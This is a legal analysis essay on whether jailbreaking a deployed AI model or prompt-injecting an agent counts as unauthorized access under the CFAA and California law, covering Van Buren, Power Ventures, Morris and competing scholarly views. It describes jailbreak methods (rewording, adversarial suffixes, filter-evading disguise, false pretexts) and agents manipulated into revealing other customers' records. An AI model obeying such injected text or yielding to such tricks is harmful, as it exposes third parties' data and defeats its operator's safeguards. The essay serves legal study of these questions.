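# Should jailbreaking a deployed AI model count as unauthorized access?

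## What a jailbreak does and what the hacking law forbids

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Providers, the companies that offer these models or products built on them, sell access to the public through chatbots and to other businesses through software connections. They also set their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its provider has trained or set it to refuse. The person who writes it usually has a valid account and types into the same text box as every other customer.

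The main US law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and substantially amended it in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) recounts the popular story that the law began when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager stumbles into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, and asked his advisers whether that could happen. The statute does not contain the word "hacking." Most of its offenses depend on access to a computer "without authorization" or on conduct that "exceeds authorized access," and lawyers disagree about whether a jailbreak is either.

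People often confuse two other questions with this one. The first is whether a jailbreak violates Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks. A jailbreak might violate that ban without being hacking, or the reverse. The second is who must pay when someone uses a jailbroken model to hurt a third person. That is mostly a matter of state injury law, which has its own tests.

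### How a model comes to refuse

A guardrail is any technical measure a provider uses to stop certain outputs. The most basic one is refusal training. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, including much that the provider would rather it did not repeat. The provider then trains the model further, on sample requests with the desired replies and on ratings of its own attempts, until a refusal is the most likely response to a forbidden kind of request. This later training adjusts the same numerical weights that produce every other answer. It does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, and it does not move that material to a separate, locked place.

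The result is a statistical tendency. For each input, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws from those probabilities with some randomness. A refusal therefore also has a probability, which depends on the wording, the language and the earlier conversation. Suppose that one wording is refused 99 times in 100 and that each attempt is independent. The chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent after 100 attempts and 87 percent after 200. A jailbreak changes the wording to make a refusal less likely on any single attempt, often by putting the request in a form that few training examples covered. The user does not switch off any part of the program, which processes the new text exactly as it processes any other.

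The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a provider or business customer places before the user's words and normally hides from the user. The model receives both as one sequence of text. It has learned to give the system prompt priority, but this too is a tendency, and other text can outweigh it. Security researchers call text that overrides a system's instructions a prompt injection. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if someone plants it in a web page or email that the system later reads.

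Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that score the user's input or the main model's output. The scoring is statistical, but ordinary code withholds the answer once a score passes a set threshold, so a filter looks more like a barrier than refusal training does. A jailbreak gets past a filter by disguising the content so that the score stays low.

Account controls work differently from all of these. Passwords, access keys (the long secret strings that a customer's software sends with each request), usage limits and bans all depend on records in a database. The server checks whether a credential belongs to an active account, and the wording of a prompt cannot change the result. A jailbreak does not affect these controls, and the user usually has to be signed in to send one.

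The question is more complicated for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them do things like search a database or send a message. An agent acts with whatever permissions the company running it has granted. Some companies give an agent access to every customer's records and rely on the system prompt to restrict it to those the user is entitled to see. Persuasive text is then enough to get other customers' records. If the company instead checks each user's entitlement in code outside the model, the same text does not give access to those records.

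Four situations mark out the range of conduct that the law has to sort:

- Case A: an account holder jailbreaks a chatbot. She signs in with her own password and words a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse.
- Case B: the same person returns after a ban. The provider has closed her account and told her so, and she opens another under a different email address.
- Case C: someone uses a stolen access key to send requests on another customer's account, whether or not any of the requests is a jailbreak.
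- Case D: someone tricks a tool-using agent into opening another customer's records.

In cases B and C, a person gets around an account control. In case A, she changes only what the model is likely to write. Case D resembles both, because the text changes what the model is likely to write but the output is a stored record about someone else.

### Access to a protected computer

Prosecutors charge § 1030(a)(2) more often than any other part of the statute. According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing it without authorization or exceeding their authorization.

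The statute does not define access, so it is unclear who accesses a computer when software acts on a person's instructions. In March 2026 a federal district court barred Perplexity, an AI company, from letting its browser assistant shop on Amazon at customers' request. According to the JOLT Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the court distinguished the customer's consent from the platform's, and Amazon had withdrawn its consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that order in August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

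That reasoning bears on case D. If an agent is a tool, it cannot commit the offense when it opens the wrong customer's file. A person must have committed it, and the natural candidate is whoever wrote the deceptive text. But the court limited its holding to the record before it, in which the assistant was doing what its user had asked. The court did not consider an agent that a stranger turns against the company running it.

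Courts read "protected computer" to cover any computer connected to the internet, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so a provider's servers qualify in all four cases.

### Authorization and the *Van Buren* decision

The main difficulty is authorization. Congress did not define "without authorization," but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and then using that access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter." Courts have generally applied the first phrase to outsiders, who have no permission, and the second to insiders who exceed the permission they have.

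Case C is easy because an access key does the same job as a password. Ohm's paradigm of access without authorization, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, is an identity thief who steals a password and uses it to get in. The jailbreaker in case A is an insider whom the provider has let in, so anyone who accuses her under (a)(2) has to show that she exceeded her authorized access.

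The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had access to a law enforcement database. A local man who was secretly working with the police asked him to look up a license plate, which was fictitious, and find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search for personal profit, although he had been trained on the department's rule against using the database for an improper purpose. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access.

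The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The government had relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition. It argued that Van Buren was entitled to obtain the license-plate data for police work, but was not entitled *so* to obtain it, meaning for this purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, rejected this reading. She wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by taking information from a part of the computer that is closed to him, such as a folder or database he may not open at all. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive for using it on that occasion made no difference.

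The majority in *Van Buren* described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which "one either can or cannot access a computer system," and either can or cannot reach certain areas within it. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, argues that this settles that the CFAA is fundamentally a trespass statute. On this reading, a person violates it by getting past a closed gate, and breaking a promise about how to behave inside is not enough.

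In case A, the decision rules out the argument that a customer who was allowed to question the model became a hacker by doing so for a bad reason. The provider can still make the narrower claim that the refused output is itself an off-limits area and the guardrail is a closed gate in front of it. But the Court was considering files and databases, and refusal training does not divide a model into anything similar. A hidden system prompt is closer to what the Court considered, because it is stored text that the provider keeps from users, and another customer's record, as in case D, is closer still.

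In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether a gate must be a technological, or "code-based," limit or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" also count. The Court leaned toward technological limits in footnote 9, where it linked its reading to the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords and to authentication, the check on whether a user's credentials allow access. Kerr, who had filed a brief urging the code-based approach, said he was puzzled that the Court could reject a conviction based on a workplace policy and still leave open whether policies count. His best explanation is that the justices settled which question to ask and left lower courts to work out which restrictions are real barriers.

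The footnote matters because providers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to bypass safety measures. If a contract could close a gate, such a clause might make an ordinary jailbreak a federal crime. Ohm thinks this unlikely. Every terms-of-service case he knows of, actual or hypothetical, involved a rule about the purpose or circumstances of use, which is the kind of rule *Van Buren* excluded from the statute. He adds that a gate suggests something visible, and a prohibition deep in unread legal text is hardly visible. A ban on jailbreaking reads most naturally as a rule about how to use a service that the customer may enter, so Ohm's first objection applies to it too.

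The federal government has largely given up the contract theory in its own prosecutions. The May 2022 charging policy in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter for its attorneys allows an "exceeds authorized access" charge only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the operator unconditionally bars the defendant from the area in question. Breaching the terms of a web service open to public registration is not enough. The policy does allow a charge against a user of a shared service who enters someone else's account, which is close to case D. It binds only federal prosecutors, so a company bringing its own lawsuit can argue for a broader reading of the law.

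The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, has gone further than the Supreme Court did. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, two employees of a debt collection firm shared a spreadsheet of passwords, and one logged in with the other's credentials. The court ruled for the employees in August 2025. The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes its remark that "the gates were up, even if the road signs" told them to turn back. The court held that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking," a current employee's breach of a computer-use policy gives the employer no CFAA claim. In October, an order in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (2025) replaced that opinion with an amended one but left the judgment unchanged. The employer still described the holding in the same terms that December, in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025). The Supreme Court declined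 to hear the case on March 30, 2026, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026), so the question in footnote 8 remains open nationally. The Third Circuit's holding also concerns employees, and a chatbot's customers are not employees.

Case B is harder on the user than case A because it involves a direct message to one person rather than a clause in standard terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), summarized in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that kept accessing Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter did so without authorization, even though users had willingly shared their logins. The Amazon ruling of August 2026 distinguished that decision and left it standing. The Justice Department likewise treats a person as unauthorized once an operator has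 expressly revoked permission in a message that the person received and understood. Ohm defends the same result, though he concedes that the weight of scholarly opinion is against him. He argues that if the law gives force to a password, it should give equal force to a clear letter.

### Intent and obtaining information

The remaining elements of (a)(2) are easier to satisfy. The access must be intentional, not accidental, but prosecutors need not show what the defendant meant to do with the information. Under the Justice Department's policy, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can do so by pointing to technology that was meant to limit access, even if it failed. A user who tries again after five refusals certainly knows that the provider does not want the question answered. Whether she also knows that her access is unauthorized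 depends on whether a refusal limits access at all.

Obtaining information requires much less than stealing it, and courts have held that reading it on a screen is enough. The statutory definition of exceeding access also requires the information to be "in the computer," a condition that fits jailbreaks badly. System prompts and customer records are in the computer, but an answer that the model composes on request did not exist before the request. To say that the user took that answer from the computer, one has to regard the model's weights as somehow containing it.

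A first offense under (a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Case C may also fall under the fraud offense in (a)(4), which covers a person who gains unauthorized access with intent to defraud and obtains something of value. Use of the computer counts as the thing of value only if it is worth more than $5,000 in a year. The Congressional Research Service reports a suggestion that this idea is outmoded now that computing is cheap, but heavy use of a large AI model on a stolen key can quickly cost more than $5,000.

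### The damage offense

Section 1030(a)(5) covers harm to the machine. Its main branch, (a)(5)(A), punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. An account holder can commit this offense because it does not require unauthorized access. Two lesser branches cover damage that the offender caused recklessly or did not foresee. Both require access "without authorization," and neither mentions exceeding authorized access, so they do not seem to cover the insider in case A.

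A prompt is clearly information that the user transmits. It is less clear that a jailbreak causes damage, which the statute defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system ..." Typical examples are viruses, deleted files and floods of traffic that knock a server offline. The Congressional Research Service also describes damage as occurring when a hacker makes a computer behave contrary to its owner's intentions, which a jailbreak does. But an ordinary jailbreak does not change the model's weights, so the next customer gets a model with the same tendency to refuse, and it is hard to identify anything whose integrity was impaired. The argument for damage is stronger when an attacker makes an agent delete or alter stored records, because that impairment remains after the conversation ends.

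### The civil claim, and why it does not settle who pays for the harm

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The violation must involve one of five listed consequences, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others include physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. Courts give the statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a civil dispute between a debt collector and its staff can help determine what counts as a crime.

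The subsection's last sentence bars suits under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. A person harmed by a jailbroken model therefore cannot use the CFAA to sue the provider for building weak guardrails. But the bar applies only to actions "under this subsection," so it does not protect the provider from claims under other laws.

A finding that the jailbreaker was a hacker would leave open whether the provider is liable for the resulting harm, because the CFAA concerns permission between the user and the computer's owner. An injured third party's claim against the provider depends on factors such as whether the provider should have expected the misuse and took reasonable care against it. Both the user and the provider can be at fault. A burglar who steals dangerous chemicals from a badly locked warehouse is guilty of burglary, and the warehouse owner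 may still be liable to injured neighbors. A court could excuse the provider because of the user's crime, but it would have to base that decision on tort law. The judges in the Amazon case also kept these questions separate. McCarthy quotes them as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could escape liability for its assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims."

The separation also protects the injured party if case A turns out not to be hacking. A user who jailbreaks a model to write messages for a swindle can still be charged with wire fraud, which requires a scheme to defraud but not unauthorized access to a computer.

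## The case that bypassing a guardrail is unauthorized access

Ido Kilovaty, who teaches law at the University of Arkansas, argues in his 2024 Lawfare essay *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a deliberate jailbreak can be a federal computer crime. He calls the technique prompt injection, but most of his examples, such as getting a model to give bomb-making steps or write malicious code, are jailbreaks.

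### From guardrail to gate

Kilovaty's argument follows the elements of § 1030(a)(2). He starts with *Van Buren*, which he reads as making authorization depend on whether a technological gate keeps a person out of part of a computer. He then argues that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly gets past that code has gone through a closed gate, just like someone who gets around a login screen or exploits a software flaw.

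He describes the test as whether code stops a user "from performing a certain action or accessing data." If blocking an action is enough, a guardrail easily qualifies as a gate. But the majority in *Van Buren* wrote about areas of a computer, such as files, folders and databases. If the block has to close off an area, someone must explain what area a forbidden answer comes from.

*Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) treats a jailbreak as exceeding authorized access. The jailbreak leads the model to disregard its restrictions, so the attacker reaches "portions of the AI" that the developers did not open to her. The essay had instead described a jailbreak as access without authorization, which suits an outsider better than a customer. Exceeding authorized access fits case A better, but it requires that the information be "in the computer."

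Both works call the restrictions "hard-coded." That describes a filter well but not refusal training, which leaves no line of code for a jailbreak to skip. In *Van Buren*, the Court did not say that a technological limit must be conventional code, so the argument can still apply to refusal training, but it is stronger against a user who got past a filter. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) disagrees, arguing that a jailbreak bypasses no actual code restriction.

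On the next element, Kilovaty says it matters little whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on the spot. In support, a prosecutor could point out that the server holds each answer in memory before sending it, so the text is briefly in the computer. Output filters are the best example, because the forbidden answer already exists on the provider's machine and only the filter keeps it from the user. A user who gets the model to write the answer in a disguised form that the filter misses obtains text that the provider's code was supposed to hold back. The weakness of this argument is that the text, unlike the database in *Van Buren*, exists only because the user asked for it.

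In some cases, intent is the easiest element to prove. Kilovaty describes an experiment in which researchers asked a chatbot for a social media post encouraging drunk driving. The chatbot refused, but it wrote the post after they added an adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate the model. Nobody types such a string by accident, so its use is evidence of intent. Other prompts are more ambiguous, and he accepts that ordinary users sometimes manipulate a model without meaning to. A nurse who is refused information about drug overdoses may get an answer by explaining that she works in a hospital, but it would be odd to call her a hacker.

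### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty argues that the law should treat prompt injection the same way as SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL, or structured query language, is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. A shopping website might take the name a visitor types and insert it into a command to find that person's orders. If the programmers were careless, a visitor can type text that the database treats as a further command and carries out, which may reveal, change or delete other people's records. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, calls SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal."

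The comparison does answer one common defense, that the jailbreaker only typed words into a box the provider invited her to use. Kerr points out that an SQL attacker also types into a web browser, just as a customer types a username. The test is what the text does, and in both attacks someone finds wording that produces a result the operator tried to prevent.

Jailbreaking resembles SQL injection less in what the attacker gets. SQL injection opens a private database of existing records, many of them about other people, which is a large part of why it looks like a break-in. In case A, the user gets a newly written answer to her own question, and nobody else's data leaves the provider's computers.

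The user's text also has a different role. A visitor to the shopping site is supposed to enter data, such as a name, and not commands for the database. A chatbot's customer is supposed to give instructions, so her jailbreak is a command entered where commands are expected, although the provider wanted the model to decline it.

Engineers also object to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command, and SQL injection is now rare on websites as a result. A language model has no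 built-in boundary between commands and data, and he thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

Jailbreaking differs from SQL injection in a way that matters legally, because it exploits the way the model normally works rather than a programmer's mistake. Kilovaty could reply that a guardrail is still a barrier even if every guardrail of its type can be bypassed. But unauthorized access is harder to identify when the supposed flaw is the same process that provides the ordinary service.

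David C prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy," a program that a less privileged person manipulates into using its broad privileges for him. That accurately describes case D, where the attack also exposes stored information about someone else. A court could therefore accept the SQL comparison in case D but reject it in case A.

Relying on Kerr also creates a problem for this side. In the article Kilovaty relies on, Kerr says he once defined unauthorized access as getting around "code-based restrictions," but came to think this too vague and replaced it with a requirement that the person bypass authentication. Kilovaty's theory is close to the definition Kerr abandoned. SQL injection is still unlawful under the newer definition, because the attacker gets into a private database without the credentials for it, but the jailbreaker in case A has honestly passed the provider's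 authentication check. Kilovaty acknowledges the problem and says Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" is difficult to apply to generative AI.

### Intended function and the Morris worm

Kerr's reason for condemning SQL injection comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the first federal appeals decision on what authorization means in the CFAA. To expose weak security on the early internet, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He released it in November 1988, and it spread much faster than he had expected, crashing computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers. The worm got in partly by guessing passwords. It also exploited errors in two ordinary programs, one that handled email and one that gave out limited information about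 a computer's users.

Morris had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with that permission could send email across the network and look up other users. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision in his indictment did not cover. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction. It reasoned that he had not used the email or user-lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function." Instead of sending mail or looking up users, he had found holes in the programs that gave him "a special and unauthorized access route into other computers."

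The decision supports Kilovaty's argument because it shows that permission to use a program does not include permission to exploit its flaws. A prosecutor could say that a customer may converse with a chatbot, as Morris could send mail, but may not enter a meaningless string of symbols that disables its refusals. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak in ordinary language. Someone who asks for forbidden instructions in the form of a short story is still using the chatbot for its intended purpose of producing text on request.

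A bigger obstacle is that Morris used the holes to enter computers where he had no account, while the jailbreaker in case A stays inside the service she signed up for. If unintended use were enough, Van Buren would have lost, since the police department did not intend him to search its database for personal profit. The reasoning in *Morris* is consistent with *Van Buren* only if "intended function" describes how a person got into a place that was otherwise closed to him. Kerr reads *Morris* this way, comparing the worm to a burglar who comes in through an open window. On that reading, the prosecution in case A still has to identify a place that was closed to the jailbreaker.

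*Morris* adds little in case B, because a banned user who opens a new account uses the sign-up page as its designers intended. The argument against her is instead that the provider has told her to stay out.

### Returning after a ban

The main authority for treating a guardrail bypass as unauthorized access is the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani*, known as *Power Ventures*. Vachani ran Power, whose website gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008, Power offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends, and it used the Facebook accounts of consenting users to spread the offer. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

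The Ninth Circuit held that Power broke the law only after it received the letter. Until then, it could reasonably have believed that its users' consent was enough. Drawing on earlier cases, the court said that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more," does not violate the CFAA, but continuing after the owner has explicitly revoked permission does, and "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. After the ban, his friend's permission is not enough to let him back in.

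In case A, these rules favor the user. A clause against jailbreaking is a term of use. A refusal doesn't revoke permission, since it applies to one request and the user may send another. The judges noted that Facebook had withdrawn permission for all access, so they did not face "the more nuanced question of exceeding authorization," which is the question in case A.

In a footnote, the court left open whether a revocation of permission would count if the provider's terms made it automatic upon any breach. A provider could adopt such terms and argue that a customer's first jailbreak ended her permission, making every later prompt unauthorized access. But such terms could turn almost any breach of contract into hacking, which the court's rule on terms of use prevents, so judges would have good reason to reject the argument.

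Case B is much stronger for the provider, because a user who signs up again after a ban seems to be doing exactly the kind of gamesmanship the court had in mind. Returning after the ban would itself be the violation, even if she used the new account only to ask for a recipe.

Her best defense is that the notice she received was not clear enough. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit relied on Facebook's individual letter to Power and on Power's admissions that it knew it lacked permission, and called the situation "a far cry from the permission skirmishes that ordinary Internet users may face." It added that getting around an IP block is not enough by itself, because the person may not know about the block or may think a roommate caused it. An automated email is weaker evidence than Facebook's letter if it says that one account is closed but not that its owner may not open another. A provider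 that wants to rely on *Power Ventures* should tell the user that the ban applies to her personally.

A provider that sues under the CFAA must also show at least $5,000 in losses. Facebook met this requirement with the hours its employees spent investigating and responding to Power Ventures. According to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016, later updated), Facebook received almost $80,000 and an injunction, which the appeals court affirmed in January 2019. The award covered only the period after Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, and included the cost of blocking Power and negotiating with it. Closing one consumer's second account would probably cost far less than $5,000.

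### State law and the words "without permission"

Some state computer crime laws cover more than the CFAA does. California's is important because several of the largest AI providers have their headquarters there. The California Legislature's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) defines access to include instructing a computer, causing output from it and communicating with it, so anyone who sends a prompt has accessed the provider's computers. Its definition of data includes information in a computer's memory or "presented on a display device," which largely resolves whether a newly written answer counts as information in the computer.

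The most useful provision for a provider is § 502(c)(2), which punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data" from it. The permission at issue is permission to take or use the data, not to enter the computer. The law firm Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* describes how the Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Christensen*, contrasted the CFAA, which criminalizes unauthorized access, with the California law, which criminalizes the unauthorized taking or use of information. California's own courts are divided on the point. If the Ninth Circuit is right, a provider in case A can concede that the user was allowed in and still argue that she had no permission to take that particular answer.

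Courts have applied § 502 more cautiously than its wording suggests. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that § 502 differs from the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but reached the same result under both, finding a violation only after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The California Court of Appeal went further in *Teran v. Superior Court* (2025), where it ordered the dismissal of a case against a former employee of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. After Diana Teran moved to the district attorney's office, she sent a colleague court decisions about the discipline of sheriff's deputies. Prosecutors charged her with using the department's data without permission because she had obtained the documents while working for the department.

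The court reasoned that requiring permission makes sense only if the computer's owner has "some dominion over, or right to control" how others use the data. The department's confidentiality policies and login warnings could not make it a crime to share purely public records. The holding covers only such records, but the reasoning is relevant to jailbreaks. If a model repeats chemistry that is available in any university library, the provider has little claim to control that information. It has a much stronger claim to control a hidden system prompt. Newly written malicious code is harder to classify, especially if the provider's terms give customers the rights to whatever the model writes for them.

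A provider could avoid this problem by relying on § 502(c)(3), which covers using "computer services" without permission. Those services include computer time and data processing, which a provider clearly controls. But the customer in case A has permission to use them, so the provider would have to argue that her permission depends on what she asks about. The banned user in case B no longer has permission, so the provision fits her well.

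California law may also be better suited to case D. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* identifies a gap in the CFAA for indirect prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text in a web page never directly accesses the system that later reads it. Section 502 punishes a person who "causes to be accessed" any computer without permission, which describes someone who works through another company's agent. It also bans introducing a "computer contaminant," meaning instructions designed, for example, to transmit information without its owner's permission. The definition mentions viruses and worms but is not limited to them. A court would have to decide whether a few sentences of English hidden in an email are "computer instructions."

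The civil remedy is broader too. An owner can sue over any damage or loss, without the CFAA's $5,000 minimum, and has three years to do so instead of two. The court may also order the losing defendant to pay the owner's legal fees.

### Which jailbreaks to prosecute

Kilovaty would limit prosecution of jailbreakers to a small set of harmful and dangerous cases. In his Lawfare essay, he gives malicious code, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material as examples, and accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech or legitimate security research. He suggests that courts may need a new approach to authorization that gives more weight to the user's state of mind and the nature of the output than to the strength of the guardrail.

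These criteria are sensible for choosing cases, but they are hard to find in § 1030(a)(2). If a guardrail is a gate, a user who tricks a model into telling a crude joke has passed through it, just as a user who obtains malware has. Under *Van Buren*, a bad purpose does not make authorized access unauthorized, and it is difficult to see why a harmless purpose would make unauthorized access authorized. The limit would then depend on prosecutors' restraint, which does not bind a company bringing a civil suit.

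Judges have not always relied on that restraint. In *Teran*, prosecutors said that they could charge people for sharing public information but probably would not do so often. The California Court of Appeal concluded instead that the legislature never meant to make that conduct a crime. A federal court could respond to Kilovaty's theory the same way.

Kilovaty says he has not resolved a further difficulty with the penalties. Obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can make an (a)(2) violation a felony, but dangerous text may have no market value, so a stolen customer list could meet the threshold while instructions for a weapon did not. He suggests that the law may eventually have to distinguish dangerous information from other information, regardless of market value.

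The five-year maximum also applies to someone who acts to further another crime or tort, which makes the problem smaller. A user who jailbreaks a model to get malware for an attack could face that penalty even if the code is worthless. California's § 502(c)(2) allows up to three years in prison with no minimum value. The gap in federal law mainly concerns people who extract dangerous material out of curiosity or to show that they can.

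Congress has singled out dangerous information before. Section 1030(a)(1), as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, covers information that the government has determined needs protection for national defense or foreign relations, along with "restricted data," a legal category for nuclear secrets. Public authorities decide what falls into these categories, but if bypassing any guardrail counted as unauthorized access under (a)(2), each provider would decide which answers its customers could go to prison for obtaining.

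## The case that prompting an open service is not unauthorized access

On the opposite view, a customer who rewords a question until the model answers it has only used the service she signed up for. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, defend this view in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, calling it "a stretch" to treat a jailbreak as hacking.

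### Asking questions the model will answer

Henderson and Lemley give the example of a model that refuses to write code for a password-cracking tool. The user then says she is teaching a class in cybersecurity research and asks for an example of an impermissible tool, and the model supplies one. She has asked a question that the model will answer, although the company did not want it to, and she has not spoofed a password or got past any actual code restriction.

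On their reading of *Van Buren*, charging for access makes no difference. A person who avoids paying by using someone else's password, as in case C, might violate the CFAA, but a subscriber who misuses what she has paid for, as in case A, does not.

They also separate the jailbreak from what the user does with the answer. If she uses the cracking tool to break into another company's computers, the break-in may violate the CFAA, but it does not turn her conversation with the chatbot into hacking.

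Kilovaty could reply that this example favors the user because refusal training was her only obstacle. If she had disguised her request to get past a filter, Henderson and Lemley could still ask which closed part of the computer she entered, but they would have to concede that she bypassed code.

The user's lie about teaching a class matters less than it may seem. A caller who tricks an employee into revealing a password has also only talked. He becomes a hacker when he uses the password to enter someone else's account. The jailbreaker in case A takes no such step, because she wanted only the answer.

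### Models that the user already holds

Some providers publish their models' numerical weights so anyone can download and run the model. A user can then remove the guardrails by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on her own examples. Henderson and Lemley think it is also a stretch to call this hacking, because the provider has already given her the entire model. Researchers have shown that a user can inspect the weights and find which of them produce the safe and unsafe behavior.

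They apply the same reasoning to an image model that its maker releases with a filter for sexual content. Some users remove the filter and make intimate images of people without their consent. That is harmful, but the users already lawfully possess the model and the filter, so the maker cannot use the CFAA against them.

The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without permission, and a person who runs a downloaded model on her own machine doesn't access anyone else's computer. The model's license may restrict what she does with the model, but it cannot make using her own computer unauthorized access.

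A prosecutor could accept all this and still argue that a hosted chatbot is different. The provider keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and the customer can only send prompts. She has never held the material the guardrail is meant to withhold, so the argument from open weights helps little in case A.

### Four kinds of prompt injection

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), are more worried about liability. They favor legal protection for security researchers, but conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" that prompt injection, including jailbreaking, violates the CFAA. Their analysis depends on whether the attacker types the prompt directly or plants it somewhere the model will read it, and on whether the attack only obtains information or also harms the system.

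Typed prompts that only obtain information include the ordinary jailbreak. If the attacker has no permission to use the model, Albert and colleagues think she is clearly liable under § 1030(a)(2), even if she means well. If she has an account, they think the result depends on which parts of *Van Buren* a court emphasizes.

In some passages, the Supreme Court wrote about *entering* an area of a computer. On that reading, a customer who types into the prompt box has entered only the area the provider opened to her. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him something confidential, without ever entering the house.

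In another passage, the Court wrote about *obtaining* information located in areas that are "off limits" to the user. Under this wording, the user need not enter those areas herself. If the provider's instructions or filters are enough to make information off limits, she is liable for obtaining it, even through a prompt box she is allowed to use. Albert and colleagues call this reading plausible but not definitive.

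They say that choosing between these readings requires a theory of what a language model's "areas" are. The prompt box, the system prompt and the underlying model could be separate areas, or the whole system could be a single area. Treating the model as just a powerful database, with no separate areas, seems more likely to reduce liability than to expand it, though they suggest the opposite. Van Buren won because he was allowed into the database, and a customer who may query an undivided model is in much the same position.

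The damage offense in (a)(5)(A) is a poor fit for these attacks. Albert and colleagues point out that courts have generally refused to treat disclosing information, even confidential information, as damage, because the data remains complete and usable. They see some risk under (a)(5)(C), which covers loss as well as damage, if an attacker with no authorization extracts private training data and the developer has to compensate the people it describes.

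Albert and colleagues think liability is much less likely when an attacker plants text that only obtains information, because an innocent person's AI system reads the text. That person is arguably the one who accesses the computer, and she does not do so intentionally.

Albert and colleagues see a greater legal risk under (a)(5)(A) when a prompt attack affects other users, whether or not the attacker has an account. They rely on *Pulte Homes*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that a union caused damage when its campaign of calls and emails reduced a company's ability to use its phone and email systems. The court defined damage to include a transmission that "weakens a sound computer system." A prompt that takes a chatbot offline for other people would meet that definition. A prompt that makes the chatbot give other customers false or biased answers might also meet it, but a prosecutor would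 have to prove that the prompt, not the model's unpredictable behavior, caused those answers.

An attacker might harm a later model by putting malicious examples on websites that developers use for training data. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker intentionally reached the model through a developer who unknowingly delivered the examples. Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory and are unsure whether a court would accept it.

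Under this analysis, case A remains a genuine dispute about *Van Buren*. The analysis also shows that the sceptical argument does not cover jailbreaks whose effects continue after the conversation and reach other people.

### Earlier cases on rules, public pages and bugs

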